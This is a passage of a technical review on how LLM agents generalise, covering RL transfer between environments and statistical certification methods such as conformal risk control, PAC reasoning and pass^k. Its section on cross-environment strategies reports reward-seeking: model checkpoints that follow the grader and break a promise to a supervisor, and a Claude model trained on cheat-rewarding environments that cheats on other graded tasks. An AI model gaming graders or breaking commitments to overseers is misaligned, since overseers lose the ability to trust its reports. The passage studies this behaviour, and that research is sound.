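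Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features*, derive bounds for selectors that may have to handle new algorithms as well as new problems. Their selector uses features of an algorithm and a problem to predict how well the two match. Some algorithm features are embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned for each algorithm during training. Others, such as statistics of the algorithm's code, are fixed beforehand. A new algorithm has no embedding, so the selector can use only its fixed features. Majumdar's policy has the same difficulty with a new tool, because it has no weights for that tool.

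Wu and colleagues' bound applies to missing pairs from a known set of problems and algorithms. If training and test pairs have the same distribution, the bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of pairs once there is plenty of data. Ten algorithms and 1,000 problems make 10,000 pairs, but these are not equivalent to 10,000 problems, because the bound does not show how well the selector will perform on problems outside the known set.

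Under distribution shift, the complexity term in the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. The error bound also grows with the 3/4 power of the chi-square distance. One common version of this distance squares the change in each kind of problem's frequency, divides by that kind's training frequency, and adds up the results. If kind B rises from 10% of problems to 15%, the distance is 0.028. If it rises to 90%, the distance is 7.1. The second change in frequency is 16 times as large as the first, but its effect on the bound is 64 times as large.

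Wu and colleagues advise against large models when the distribution shift is strong, because their error bound also grows with the network's weights. This is weak evidence against large models, since an upper bound can grow when the actual error does not. In *Bench2Robust*, some larger language models lost less performance than a small one when tools failed.

### Reinforcement learning in five environments

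Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. They used five environments, all in text:

- WebShop: find and buy a product on a shopping site.
- SearchQA: answer questions with a search engine.
- TextCraft: make items under rules from the game Minecraft.
- AlfWorld: do household tasks.
- BabyAI: move around a grid and handle objects.

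Xi and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 as agents using GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several runs on the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Their tests include 7,920 runs, eight on each of 990 problems, but cover only five environments.

The first experiments looked at transfer within an environment. Each environment's problems were divided into easy and hard according to how well the untrained 7B model did on them. The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard test problems.

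| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy problems | Trained on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| AlfWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy problems alone raised the score on hard WebShop problems by 60.1 points, most of the gain from training on hard ones. Easy and hard problems had the same tools and feedback, so the agent could reuse what it had learned about them. Training also shortened runs. In BabyAI, the 3B model went from 10.8 turns per run to 4.2 after training on easy problems.

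Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy problems before hard ones, and say that this order does best in most cases. In their results it has the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so the evidence for it is weaker than they claim.

In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee for this limited kind of transfer. They train a policy on single steps from expert runs, rewarding it for choosing the expert's action. They assume that every state in deployment resembles some training state where the expert would take the same action, and that any policy's action probabilities in the two states differ by at most δ in total variation distance. Under these assumptions, the trained policy's chance of finishing in the fewest possible steps can fall below the untrained policy's by at most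 4δ for each remaining step. With 20 steps left and δ = 0.0125, the bound allows a drop of 1, so it is vacuous.

A tighter version of one inequality in the proof would halve that loss. The assumption is a bigger problem. It cannot hold for every policy, because for any two distinct states, some policy will act differently in them. If it applies only to the trained and untrained policies, it builds in much of the generalisation that the theorem is supposed to explain. Hu and colleagues extend the guarantee to shorter subtasks, but each subtask is the opening part of a full task, not a task in a new environment.

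Xi and colleagues found much less transfer between environments. The next table gives the 7B model's scores after training in one environment and the average change in its scores in the other four.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
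| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3B model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. Much of the 7B model's gain elsewhere came from BabyAI, where training in any other environment raised the score by 6 to 13 points. Its average gain elsewhere falls to 1.7 points when BabyAI is excluded as a test environment.

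The sign of the average effect is uncertain. Treating the five figures in the last column as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for their mean of about −1.5 to 8.4 points. They are not independent, because the same five environments serve for both training and testing.

Some larger effects have plausible explanations. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole request into the shop's search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details. But training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, even though both environments involve searching.

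Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. The 3B model's result casts doubt on this explanation, because training on BabyAI raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The effect depends on the model as well as the pair of environments, so developers could not have predicted the drop from a description of the environments alone.

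OpenAgent's RL model lost little performance in a medical setting with the same underlying structure as its training tasks, so transfer may depend more on task structure than on whether the subject is familiar.

### A second environment, or all five

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment until its performance levelled off, then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. They conclude that the second stage largely preserves performance in the first environment and produces scores in the second that match or exceed those from training there alone. The first conclusion fits most pairs. The score in the first environment fell by 2.0 points on average, but training on SearchQA after TextCraft cut the TextCraft score by 9.3 points.

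The second conclusion is too favourable, because the model beat the score from training in the second environment alone in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and scored 2.3 points lower on average. For example, it scored 75.6 on BabyAI after training on AlfWorld and then BabyAI, compared with 88.8 after training on BabyAI alone. In Baxter's terms, the first environment should reduce the number of examples needed in the second. The final scores show no such benefit, though training in the first environment may have made the second stage faster.

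Across all 20 pairs, training in two environments produced an average gain of 3.8 points in the three unseen ones, compared with 3.4 points in unseen environments after training in one. Results varied widely between pairs, from an average loss of 4.9 points after AlfWorld then WebShop to an average gain of 15.1 after AlfWorld then SearchQA. Training order also mattered, as the model scored 40.6 on TextCraft after BabyAI then SearchQA, but 25.0 after SearchQA then BabyAI.

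Xi and colleagues trained one model on a random mixture of all five environments and others on the five environments one after another. The mixture gave strong results overall, and sequential training did about as well, with more forgetting in AlfWorld and SearchQA. A developer who knows where an agent will work can therefore train it for several environments at once. These experiments provide no evidence about new environments, because every model was trained on all five.

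### Learning the rules of a new environment

RL reinforces successful runs, so it needs a model that tries different approaches and sometimes succeeds. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three puzzles: Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) and Sudoku. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved in one attempt and in at least one of eight attempts.

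| Training | Sokoban, 1 / 8 attempts | FrozenLake, 1 / 8 attempts | Sudoku, 1 / 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| RL | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RL with a clearer description of the board | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| Practice at predicting the board, then the same RL | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

On Sokoban and FrozenLake, ordinary RL raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed. On Sokoban, the trained model succeeded in 25.6% of single attempts and solved 34% of problems within eight attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 25.6% chance of success, eight attempts would have solved 91% of the problems, so the model kept succeeding on some problems and failing on others. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse,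 but two of the four models they trained also improved on Sokoban with eight attempts.

The three puzzles present the board as strings of symbols that the model finds hard to predict. RL improved both measures in AlfWorld and WebShop, which use ordinary language. Chen and colleagues' remedy for the puzzles starts with the model's own attempts, in which it describes the current board and predicts the next one. They replace these descriptions and predictions with the true boards, use the result for SFT, and then run RL. This worked well, but it requires access to the environment's true state during training, which a live website may not provide.

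Newer models can learn a good deal about a new environment without changing their weights. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times and could draw on earlier attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and improved by 23.0 points between its early and late attempts. GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1 and improved by 23.8. The top human player averaged 53.5 but peaked at 84.3, above Opus 5.5's 80.1. Li and colleagues selected the top player by peak score, which favours the human in the peak comparison.

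Claude Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points when its prompt included complete records of its earlier attempts and got 5.1 points worse when it kept nothing between attempts, which shows that the improvement depended on memory. Agents could also learn more slowly when the characters or layout changed but the rules stayed the same, so part of what they learned was specific to one game.

These results are more encouraging than those from the small Qwen models, but 20 games are a small sample of environments. The five hardest games each count three times as much as the others, so the set is equivalent to about 15 equally weighted games. If the games were random draws from a larger population, the Hoeffding margin for a model's average score would be 35 points.

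### Strategies that work in every environment

An agent that does well in a new environment may have carried over a useful skill, such as writing precise searches. It may also have learned a strategy that earns reward wherever a grader (a program or model) scores its runs. A reward-seeking agent acts on what it believes the grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, at equal compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

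A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own specialised trick, and a general strategy earns full reward in all of them, as each trick does in its own. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than any one trick. Each round of training takes place in one environment and makes every strategy that works there 1% more common relative to those that do not. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the general strategy is still 1,000 times rarer than that environment's trick, because both have grown equally. If the rounds are split evenly over five environments, each trick grows for only 200 rounds while the general strategy grows for all 1,000, and it ends up about three times as common as any one trick. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out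 very rare.

The same calculation applies to good general strategies, such as reading a tool's description before using it. Varied training can therefore cause both reward-seeking and the habits that developers want to transfer to new tasks.

A trait can spread without being rewarded itself. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. A separate trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany low quality.

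In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents swap the two styles. If each copy tends to write in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

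They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the later models were not simply more responsive to whatever the documents stated.

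Another test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one RL run, but it does not test the prediction about variety, which would require runs with the same compute and different numbers of environments. The growth may depend on the model or the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find it.

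Good scores in held-out environments cannot rule out reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that shares their aims, so both have the same expected score. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which the difference became visible. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks. On requests that involved no grading, it behaved no worse than ordinary Claude unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

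For that model, whether a task had a grader affected what carried over more than the task's subject did. Nearly all benchmark environments have graders, so even 740 of them could be a poor sample of the ungraded settings in which people use agents.

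## Certifying a finished policy on fresh problems

Developers who know the setting where a policy will be used can avoid the vacuous bounds for large networks. They finish training, freeze the policy and only then draw a calibration set, a sample of fresh problems from that setting. The policy cannot have adapted to these problems, so Hoeffding's bound for one fixed policy applies, regardless of the policy's size. When failures are rare, exact binomial probabilities give a tighter bound. A policy that fails on more than 1% of problems has less than a 5% chance of solving 300 in a row, so 300 successes in 300 attempts certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

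If the policy fails too often, this test confirms the problem but doesn't reduce the failures. Many systems, however, have a setting that trades usefulness for caution, such as how confident an agent must be before it acts without asking a person. Developers can also use the calibration set to choose that setting, and the bound still doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### Choosing a threshold

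*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure that works when more caution never raises the loss on a run. Suppose an agent gives each finished run a risk score and hands the riskiest runs to a person. The loss is 1 if the agent delivers a wrong result and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the highest expected loss the developers will accept.

1. They run the frozen agent on n calibration problems and record each run's score and whether its result was wrong.
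2. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong results with scores at or below it, which the agent would have delivered.
3. They pick the highest threshold at which (count + 1) / (n + 1) is at most ε.

With 1,000 calibration problems and an ε of 5%, the count can be at most 49. The expected loss on the next problem is then at most 5%.

The added 1 stands for the next problem. If the developers already knew its result, they could choose the threshold so that the agent delivered wrong results on at most 5% of the 1,001 problems. The next problem is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the chance of the agent delivering a wrong result on it would be at most 5%. Because the developers don't know its result, they assume the worst, which can only lower the threshold and so cannot raise that chance.

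The step "equally likely to be any of the 1,001" requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the same problems is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not for a stream in which later problems tend to be harder.

The 5% is a share of all problems, including those that go to a person. If the agent delivers only half of its results, up to 10% of the delivered ones may be wrong. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on finding polyps in medical images, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the target,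 partly because of chance in the test images.

*Learn then Test* gives a guarantee for the particular setting chosen, and does not need the cost to fall as caution increases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each of N candidate settings as a hypothesis to reject, namely that its expected cost exceeds ε. If a setting's average cost on the calibration set is Ĉ, below ε, its p-value in the version that *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives is

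exp( −2n(ε − Ĉ)² )

This limits the probability of seeing an average as low as Ĉ if the expected cost were ε or more. Developers keep every setting whose p-value is at most δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings they keep have an expected cost of at most ε, so they can pick whichever is most useful.

Suppose there are 1,000 problems, ε is 10% and δ is 5%. A single setting passes if its average loss is at most 6.1%, but with 100 settings the limit for each drops to 3.8%. Fixed-sequence testing keeps the limit at 6.1% for every setting. Developers order the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, test each one at the full δ, and stop at the first failure.

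### Skipping the long reasoning

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses fixed-sequence testing to save computation. A language model often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning for problems it could have answered directly. The method uses a non-thinking model first and calls a slower thinking model only when the first answer looks uncertain.

The name stands for "probably approximately correct". Let f(x) be the thinking model's answer to problem x, g(x) the combined system's answer, and ℓ a loss that compares them. The expected loss is R = E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))]. The system is (ε, α)-PAC efficient if

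P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability is over calibration samples, so α has the role of δ in *Learn then Test*. Calibration has five steps.

1. Developers fix the two models, the loss, an uncertainty score and an increasing list of thresholds.
2. The non-thinking model answers the calibration problems, and each answer gets an uncertainty score. One such score is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Another is 1 minus the confidence that the model states when asked.
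3. The thinking model answers a random selection of the same problems, and weights correct for the rest.
4. For each threshold, the developers compute an upper confidence bound on the loss of a system that keeps cheap answers with scores below the threshold. The other problems add no loss, because there the system gives the thinking model's own answer.
5. They go up the list until a bound exceeds ε, and use the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the system always calls the thinking model.

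The expected loss never falls as the threshold rises, so the list has a first unsafe threshold, which does not depend on the calibration data. To end at any unsafe threshold, the procedure must accept this first one. It does so only if the upper bound on the expected loss there is too low, which has probability at most α.

The experiments paired two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They used 300 calibration problems from MATH-500 (mathematics), 500 from ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and 450 from Arena-Hard (open-ended writing). The table gives averages over 100 random splits for MATH-500 and ZebraLogic, with α at 5% and the score based on token probabilities. The loss is 1 if the thinking model is right and the combined system is wrong.

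| | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance (ε) | 3% | 8% |
| Measured loss | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Problems sent to the thinking model | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Tokens saved | 37.6% | 23.1% |
| Money saved | 54% | 57% |
| Splits with a test loss within ε | 89 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The system saved a larger percentage of money than of tokens because the cheaper model's output tokens cost a third as much. On Arena-Hard, the loss was the distance between numerical representations of the two answers' meanings. With a tolerance of 0.08, the measured loss was about 0.06, and the system used about 40% fewer tokens.

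The last row of the table is below 95 for both datasets. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the expected loss, because the loss on 200 or 500 test problems also depends on chance. But the upper bound in these experiments is calculated from repeated random draws from the calibration problems. It allows for chance in those draws but not in which problems the calibration set contains. *PAC Reasoning* acknowledges that a guarantee for new problems has to cover both. With the paper's settings, when losses are rare, the two errors are about equal, so the bound's standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.4. A nominal 95% bound then holds about 88% of the time.

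Safer bounds can lead to much smaller savings. In a simulation with 500 calibration problems and rare, fully observed losses, a bound based on a large-sample approximation led to an unsafe threshold 11.7% of the time. An exact binomial bound reduced this to 4.3%. Hoeffding's bound never led to an unsafe threshold, but it also never allowed any savings, because its margin for 500 problems is more than 5 percentage points and the tolerance was 1%.

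The loss is relative to the thinking model, so a small loss does not mean the answers are correct. In the mathematics and logic tests, a 3% tolerance means the combined system's accuracy is at most 3 points below the thinking model's. If the thinking model solves 60% of problems, the guarantee is an accuracy of at least 57%. If the thinking model solves none, any combined system has a loss of zero.

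### Problems that arrive one at a time

A company that launches a service without a calibration set may want to adjust the threshold as requests arrive. Computing an ordinary 95% bound after every request is not enough, because each check is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass. The company also observes the loss only when it calls the thinking model. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems.

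Their system sometimes calls the thinking model even when the cheap answer looks certain, and gives the losses it finds there extra weight to make up for those it misses. For each candidate threshold, it also keeps an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the threshold is safe. After each problem, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(ε − Z)

where Z is the weighted loss and λ the size of the bet, chosen before the problem arrives. If the threshold is unsafe, the gambler's expected money never grows. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The system therefore accepts a threshold once its gambler and those for all lower thresholds have reached 1/α. With α = 10%, ε = 8% and λ = 1, a gambler multiplies the money by 1.08 on each problem without an observed loss, so 30 such problems in a row take it past 10.

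If requests are independent draws from one distribution, the expected loss stays within ε at every moment with probability at least 1 − α. On a mixture of two benchmarks with a tolerance of 8%, the system called the thinking model on 19% of problems and saved 41% of tokens. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality called it on nearly every problem.

When Yu and colleagues made the problems harder over time, a threshold fixed on earlier, easier problems let the loss rise above the tolerance, while the adaptive system stayed within it. A fixed threshold can also waste tokens. In *PAC Reasoning*, a system calibrated on MATH-500 sent 98% of problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, to the thinking model. The system had no loss, but it used 33% more tokens than the thinking model alone because it first wrote an answer without that model. The outcome depends on whether the uncertainty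 score rises when problems get harder.

Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for arbitrary streams, but it bounds a weighted average of past losses, not the loss on the current kind of problem, and it requires more evidence before the system accepts a threshold. They recommend the faster rule in practice because it controlled the loss in their experiments, although their theorem for changing streams does not cover that rule.

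### Actions that change what comes next

The same procedures can determine whether an agent should act, but they need a risk score. For tool use, Liu trains a small network to produce this score. It uses a language model's internal representations to predict whether a sequence of calls will succeed. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the system then hands over more of the work.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. A second model scores each tap or keystroke before it happens, and the agent carries out only those with scores up to a threshold. Feng and colleagues say that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous ones, on average. But their formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, so if the agent carries out half of its proposals, up to 2% of its autonomous actions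 may be harmful. Because the limit applies per action, up to 20% of runs could include a harmful action if each run has 20 proposed actions.

Exchangeability is doubtful here as well, because actions in the same run are related. Blocking one also changes the screens that follow, much as a learner's mistakes lead it to states its expert never visited. Feng and colleagues split their calibration data into blocks and reweight it for changes in the apps people use, which may reduce the problem but does not make individual actions exchangeable.

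Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on whole runs instead. They give each step j a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

The system delivers a result if the combined score is low enough. The steps may depend on one another in any way, since only complete runs have to be exchangeable. But long runs can easily look risky even when each step has a low score. For example, 40 steps with a score of 0.05 each give a combined score of 0.87.

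Opoku and Banahene also show that calibrating on final answers alone can miss failures. For example, an agent might give the right answer but cite a document that doesn't support it. The rate of delivered runs with any failure is the rate with a wrong answer plus the rate with a right answer and a hidden failure. A threshold set from final answers limits only the wrong-answer rate.

Recorded runs are valid evidence about a threshold applied after a run has ended, because the threshold leaves the run unchanged. Changing the policy, however, changes the runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of an old policy whose cost is acceptable and limits how far a new policy may depart from it. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As β increases,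 the resulting policy moves from nearly the old one to the new one.

Developers estimate the cost for each β by applying importance weighting to the old records. They can compute the weights because they know both policies, and the unknown probabilities of the tools' replies cancel out if the tools have not changed. The procedure starts from a small β, increases it and stops at the first failure, because picking the largest β that looks safe would favour estimates that are too low by luck. The expected cost can exceed the target by at most a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one record were different.

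In a test on designing sequences under constraints, over 80% of the uncapped policy's proposals soon broke the constraints, and the cap brought the rate down to chosen levels. With moderate caps, the policy also found slightly better sequences, but these caps had tolerances above 60%. Prinster and colleagues did not test long tool-using runs, which make the weights noisy. Their theorem also assumes exact weights, but in practice they use approximate ones.

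### Testing many versions

Suppose developers test a version of a policy on 1,000 calibration problems, see it fail, retrain it and test again on the same problems. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes could reach 100%. An upper limit on the failure rate needs a margin of 3.9 percentage points for one version, and the union bound increases this margin to 5.5 points for 20 versions fixed in advance.

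Retrained versions are not fixed in advance, but how much the margin must widen depends on how much the developers learn from each test. If they see only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass, the twentieth version is whatever they would build after 19 failures. The test problems have no other influence on it, so the margin is still 5.5 points. If they see the exact number of failures each time, every test has 1,001 possible results, so there could be 1,001¹⁹ different twentieth versions, and the margin that covers them all is about 26 points. Reuse seems to do less harm than this in practice, as the Kaggle competitions suggested, but a certificate has to allow for the worst case.

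Calibration settings also count as versions. Developers who try five uncertainty scores with *PAC Reasoning* and keep the one that saves the most tokens should run each at α/5.

### Test problems in the training data

Correcting for the number of versions does not help if the policy has trained on the test problems. Suppose 40% of a 500-task test has leaked, and the policy solves all the leaked tasks but only 60% of the others. Its expected score is 76%, and Hoeffding's margin is 6 points. The interval of roughly 70% to 82% excludes the 60% success rate that users would see on new tasks. A larger test with the same share of leaked tasks would give a narrower interval around the same wrong figure.

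Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the tasks in this software engineering test as real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, so both the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 and gave it up in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

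Developers can protect themselves by writing new problems after training ends or by keeping a private set. A company can sample recent requests from its own users, and these also match the deployment distribution.

### What the grader measures

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that some of its tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found such tests in at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes.

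Graders can also pass work that is wrong. A calibration bound limits the cost that the grader records, and the intended cost can be higher:

intended failure rate ≤ recorded failure rate + false-pass rate

The false-pass rate is the share of all runs that fail but get a pass from the grader. Grading a million runs automatically would make the bound on the recorded rate very tight, but it would not measure the false-pass rate. To estimate that rate, a more reliable judge, usually a person, has to check a random sample of runs. If people check 200 runs and find no false passes, the false-pass rate is at most 1.5% with 95% confidence.

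For open-ended tasks, where this matters most, Yu and colleagues use a language model as the judge, so their tolerance limits the losses measured by that judge. The distance used for Arena-Hard could be small between two answers that differ only by the word "not".

People should check runs from the finished policy. Training against a grader rewards runs that the grader wrongly passes, so a false-pass rate measured on an earlier version of the policy may be too low.

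## What a good average leaves open: subgroups, rare failures and safety

A calibrated bound limits a policy's average loss, but very different policies can have the same average. An agent that fails on 5% of requests may fail every time for one small group of users, or now and then for everyone. Most of its failures may be trivial and a few disastrous. Developers can bound some of these risks separately, but they usually need more data or stronger assumptions.

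### Guarantees for groups

A marginal guarantee bounds the expected loss over the whole problem distribution, while a conditional guarantee bounds it within each specified group of problems, such as algebra questions or requests in Portuguese. A marginal guarantee implies a weak conditional one. If the overall expected loss is at most ε and a group makes up a share p of all problems, the group's expected loss is at most ε/p, because its losses alone would otherwise push the total above ε. If the overall failure rate is at most 5%, for example, the policy can still fail on up to 25% of the problems in a group that makes up a fifth of the distribution, and on every problem in a group that makes up 5% or less.

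The strictest conditional guarantee would treat every possible problem as its own group. The system in *PAC Reasoning* keeps a faster model's answer when it looks certain and calls a slower thinking model otherwise. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, cite a proof that this system could meet the strictest guarantee only by calling the thinking model on almost every problem.

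When a problem is so rare that the calibration set almost certainly does not contain it, the calibration data look the same whether the non-thinking model's answer is right or wrong. If the answer is wrong, a 95% guarantee requires the system to call the thinking model at least 95% of the time. Because the system cannot tell the two cases apart, it must do the same when the answer is right. Almost any request in ordinary language is rare in this sense. Only an assumption about how problems resemble one another could avoid this conclusion.

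Huang and colleagues therefore settle for a guarantee for each group. Their method, G-PAC, divides the calibration set by group and sets a separate threshold for each. They tested it on mathematics problems grouped by subject (MATH-500), logic puzzles grouped by difficulty (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table gives results, in percent, for the uncertainty score based on token probabilities. "Excess" is how far losses within groups exceeded the tolerance.

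| | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Average loss, single threshold | 3.1 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| Average loss, threshold for each group | 2.8 | 4.2 | 11.6 |
| Excess, single threshold | 1.0 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Excess, threshold for each group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens saved, single threshold | 56.9 | 27.7 | 8.7 |
| Tokens saved, threshold for each group | 43.4 | 10.9 | 13.8 |

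With a single threshold, the average loss was within the tolerance on all three datasets, but the loss exceeded it for some groups, including precalculus and the largest logic puzzles. Using a separate threshold for each group fixed this, but reduced the token savings on ZebraLogic by more than half. On GPQA, separate thresholds saved more tokens than the single one.

Huang and colleagues attribute the lost savings to smaller calibration samples, and more calibration data recovered some of the savings. Part of the loss would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the cheap model is always right on half of the problems and wrong on 10% of the other half, and its uncertainty score doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. With a tolerance of 5%, the cheap model can answer everything under a marginal guarantee, but under a group guarantee it can answer only half of the harder group, or three-quarters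 of all problems. Huang and colleagues prove that the best division into groups never reduces the use of the cheap model, but the groups that matter to users may not be the best ones for saving tokens.

Small groups also make the statistics less reliable. If 300 calibration problems were spread evenly over the seven subjects in MATH-500, each subject would have about 43. An exact binomial bound needs at least 59 problems without a loss to certify a 5% limit, so the cheap model could never answer under that bound. The experiments instead use a large-sample approximation, which gives an upper bound of zero for any group without recorded losses. The 95% confidence applies to each group separately, so with seven groups the chance that at least one threshold is unsafe can reach 30%.

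When nobody has labelled the groups, a variant called C-PAC forms them by clustering the uncertainty scores. It also removed the excess losses, but problems with similar uncertainty scores don't necessarily come from the same group of users. The failing requests about an unfamiliar calendar, from the earlier example, could be spread across three clusters. The loss in each cluster could then stay within the tolerance even if the users of that calendar never got a correct result.

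### Eight runs out of eight

Suppose two agents both succeed on 80% of runs. The first solves the same 80% of tasks every time and never solves the rest. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, independently on each attempt. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on 80% of the tasks, and the second does so on about 17% (0.8⁸).

The measure pass^k, used in customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs on a randomly chosen task. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, pass^k is the average of pᵏ over tasks. For an average success rate of 80%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%. An agent that succeeds on 50% of single runs has a pass^8 of 11% if its chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, but only 0.4% if its chance is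 50% on every task.

To estimate pass^k without bias from n runs on a task, of which c succeeded, developers compute the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 for that task is 9/45, or 20%. Simply raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, which is too high on average because it treats the observed rate as exact.

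A generalisation guarantee can cover repeated success if developers change how they measure loss. They can run the agent eight times on each problem and record a loss of 0 if all eight runs succeed and 1 otherwise. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 problems is still 4.3 percentage points, but the test takes 8,000 runs.

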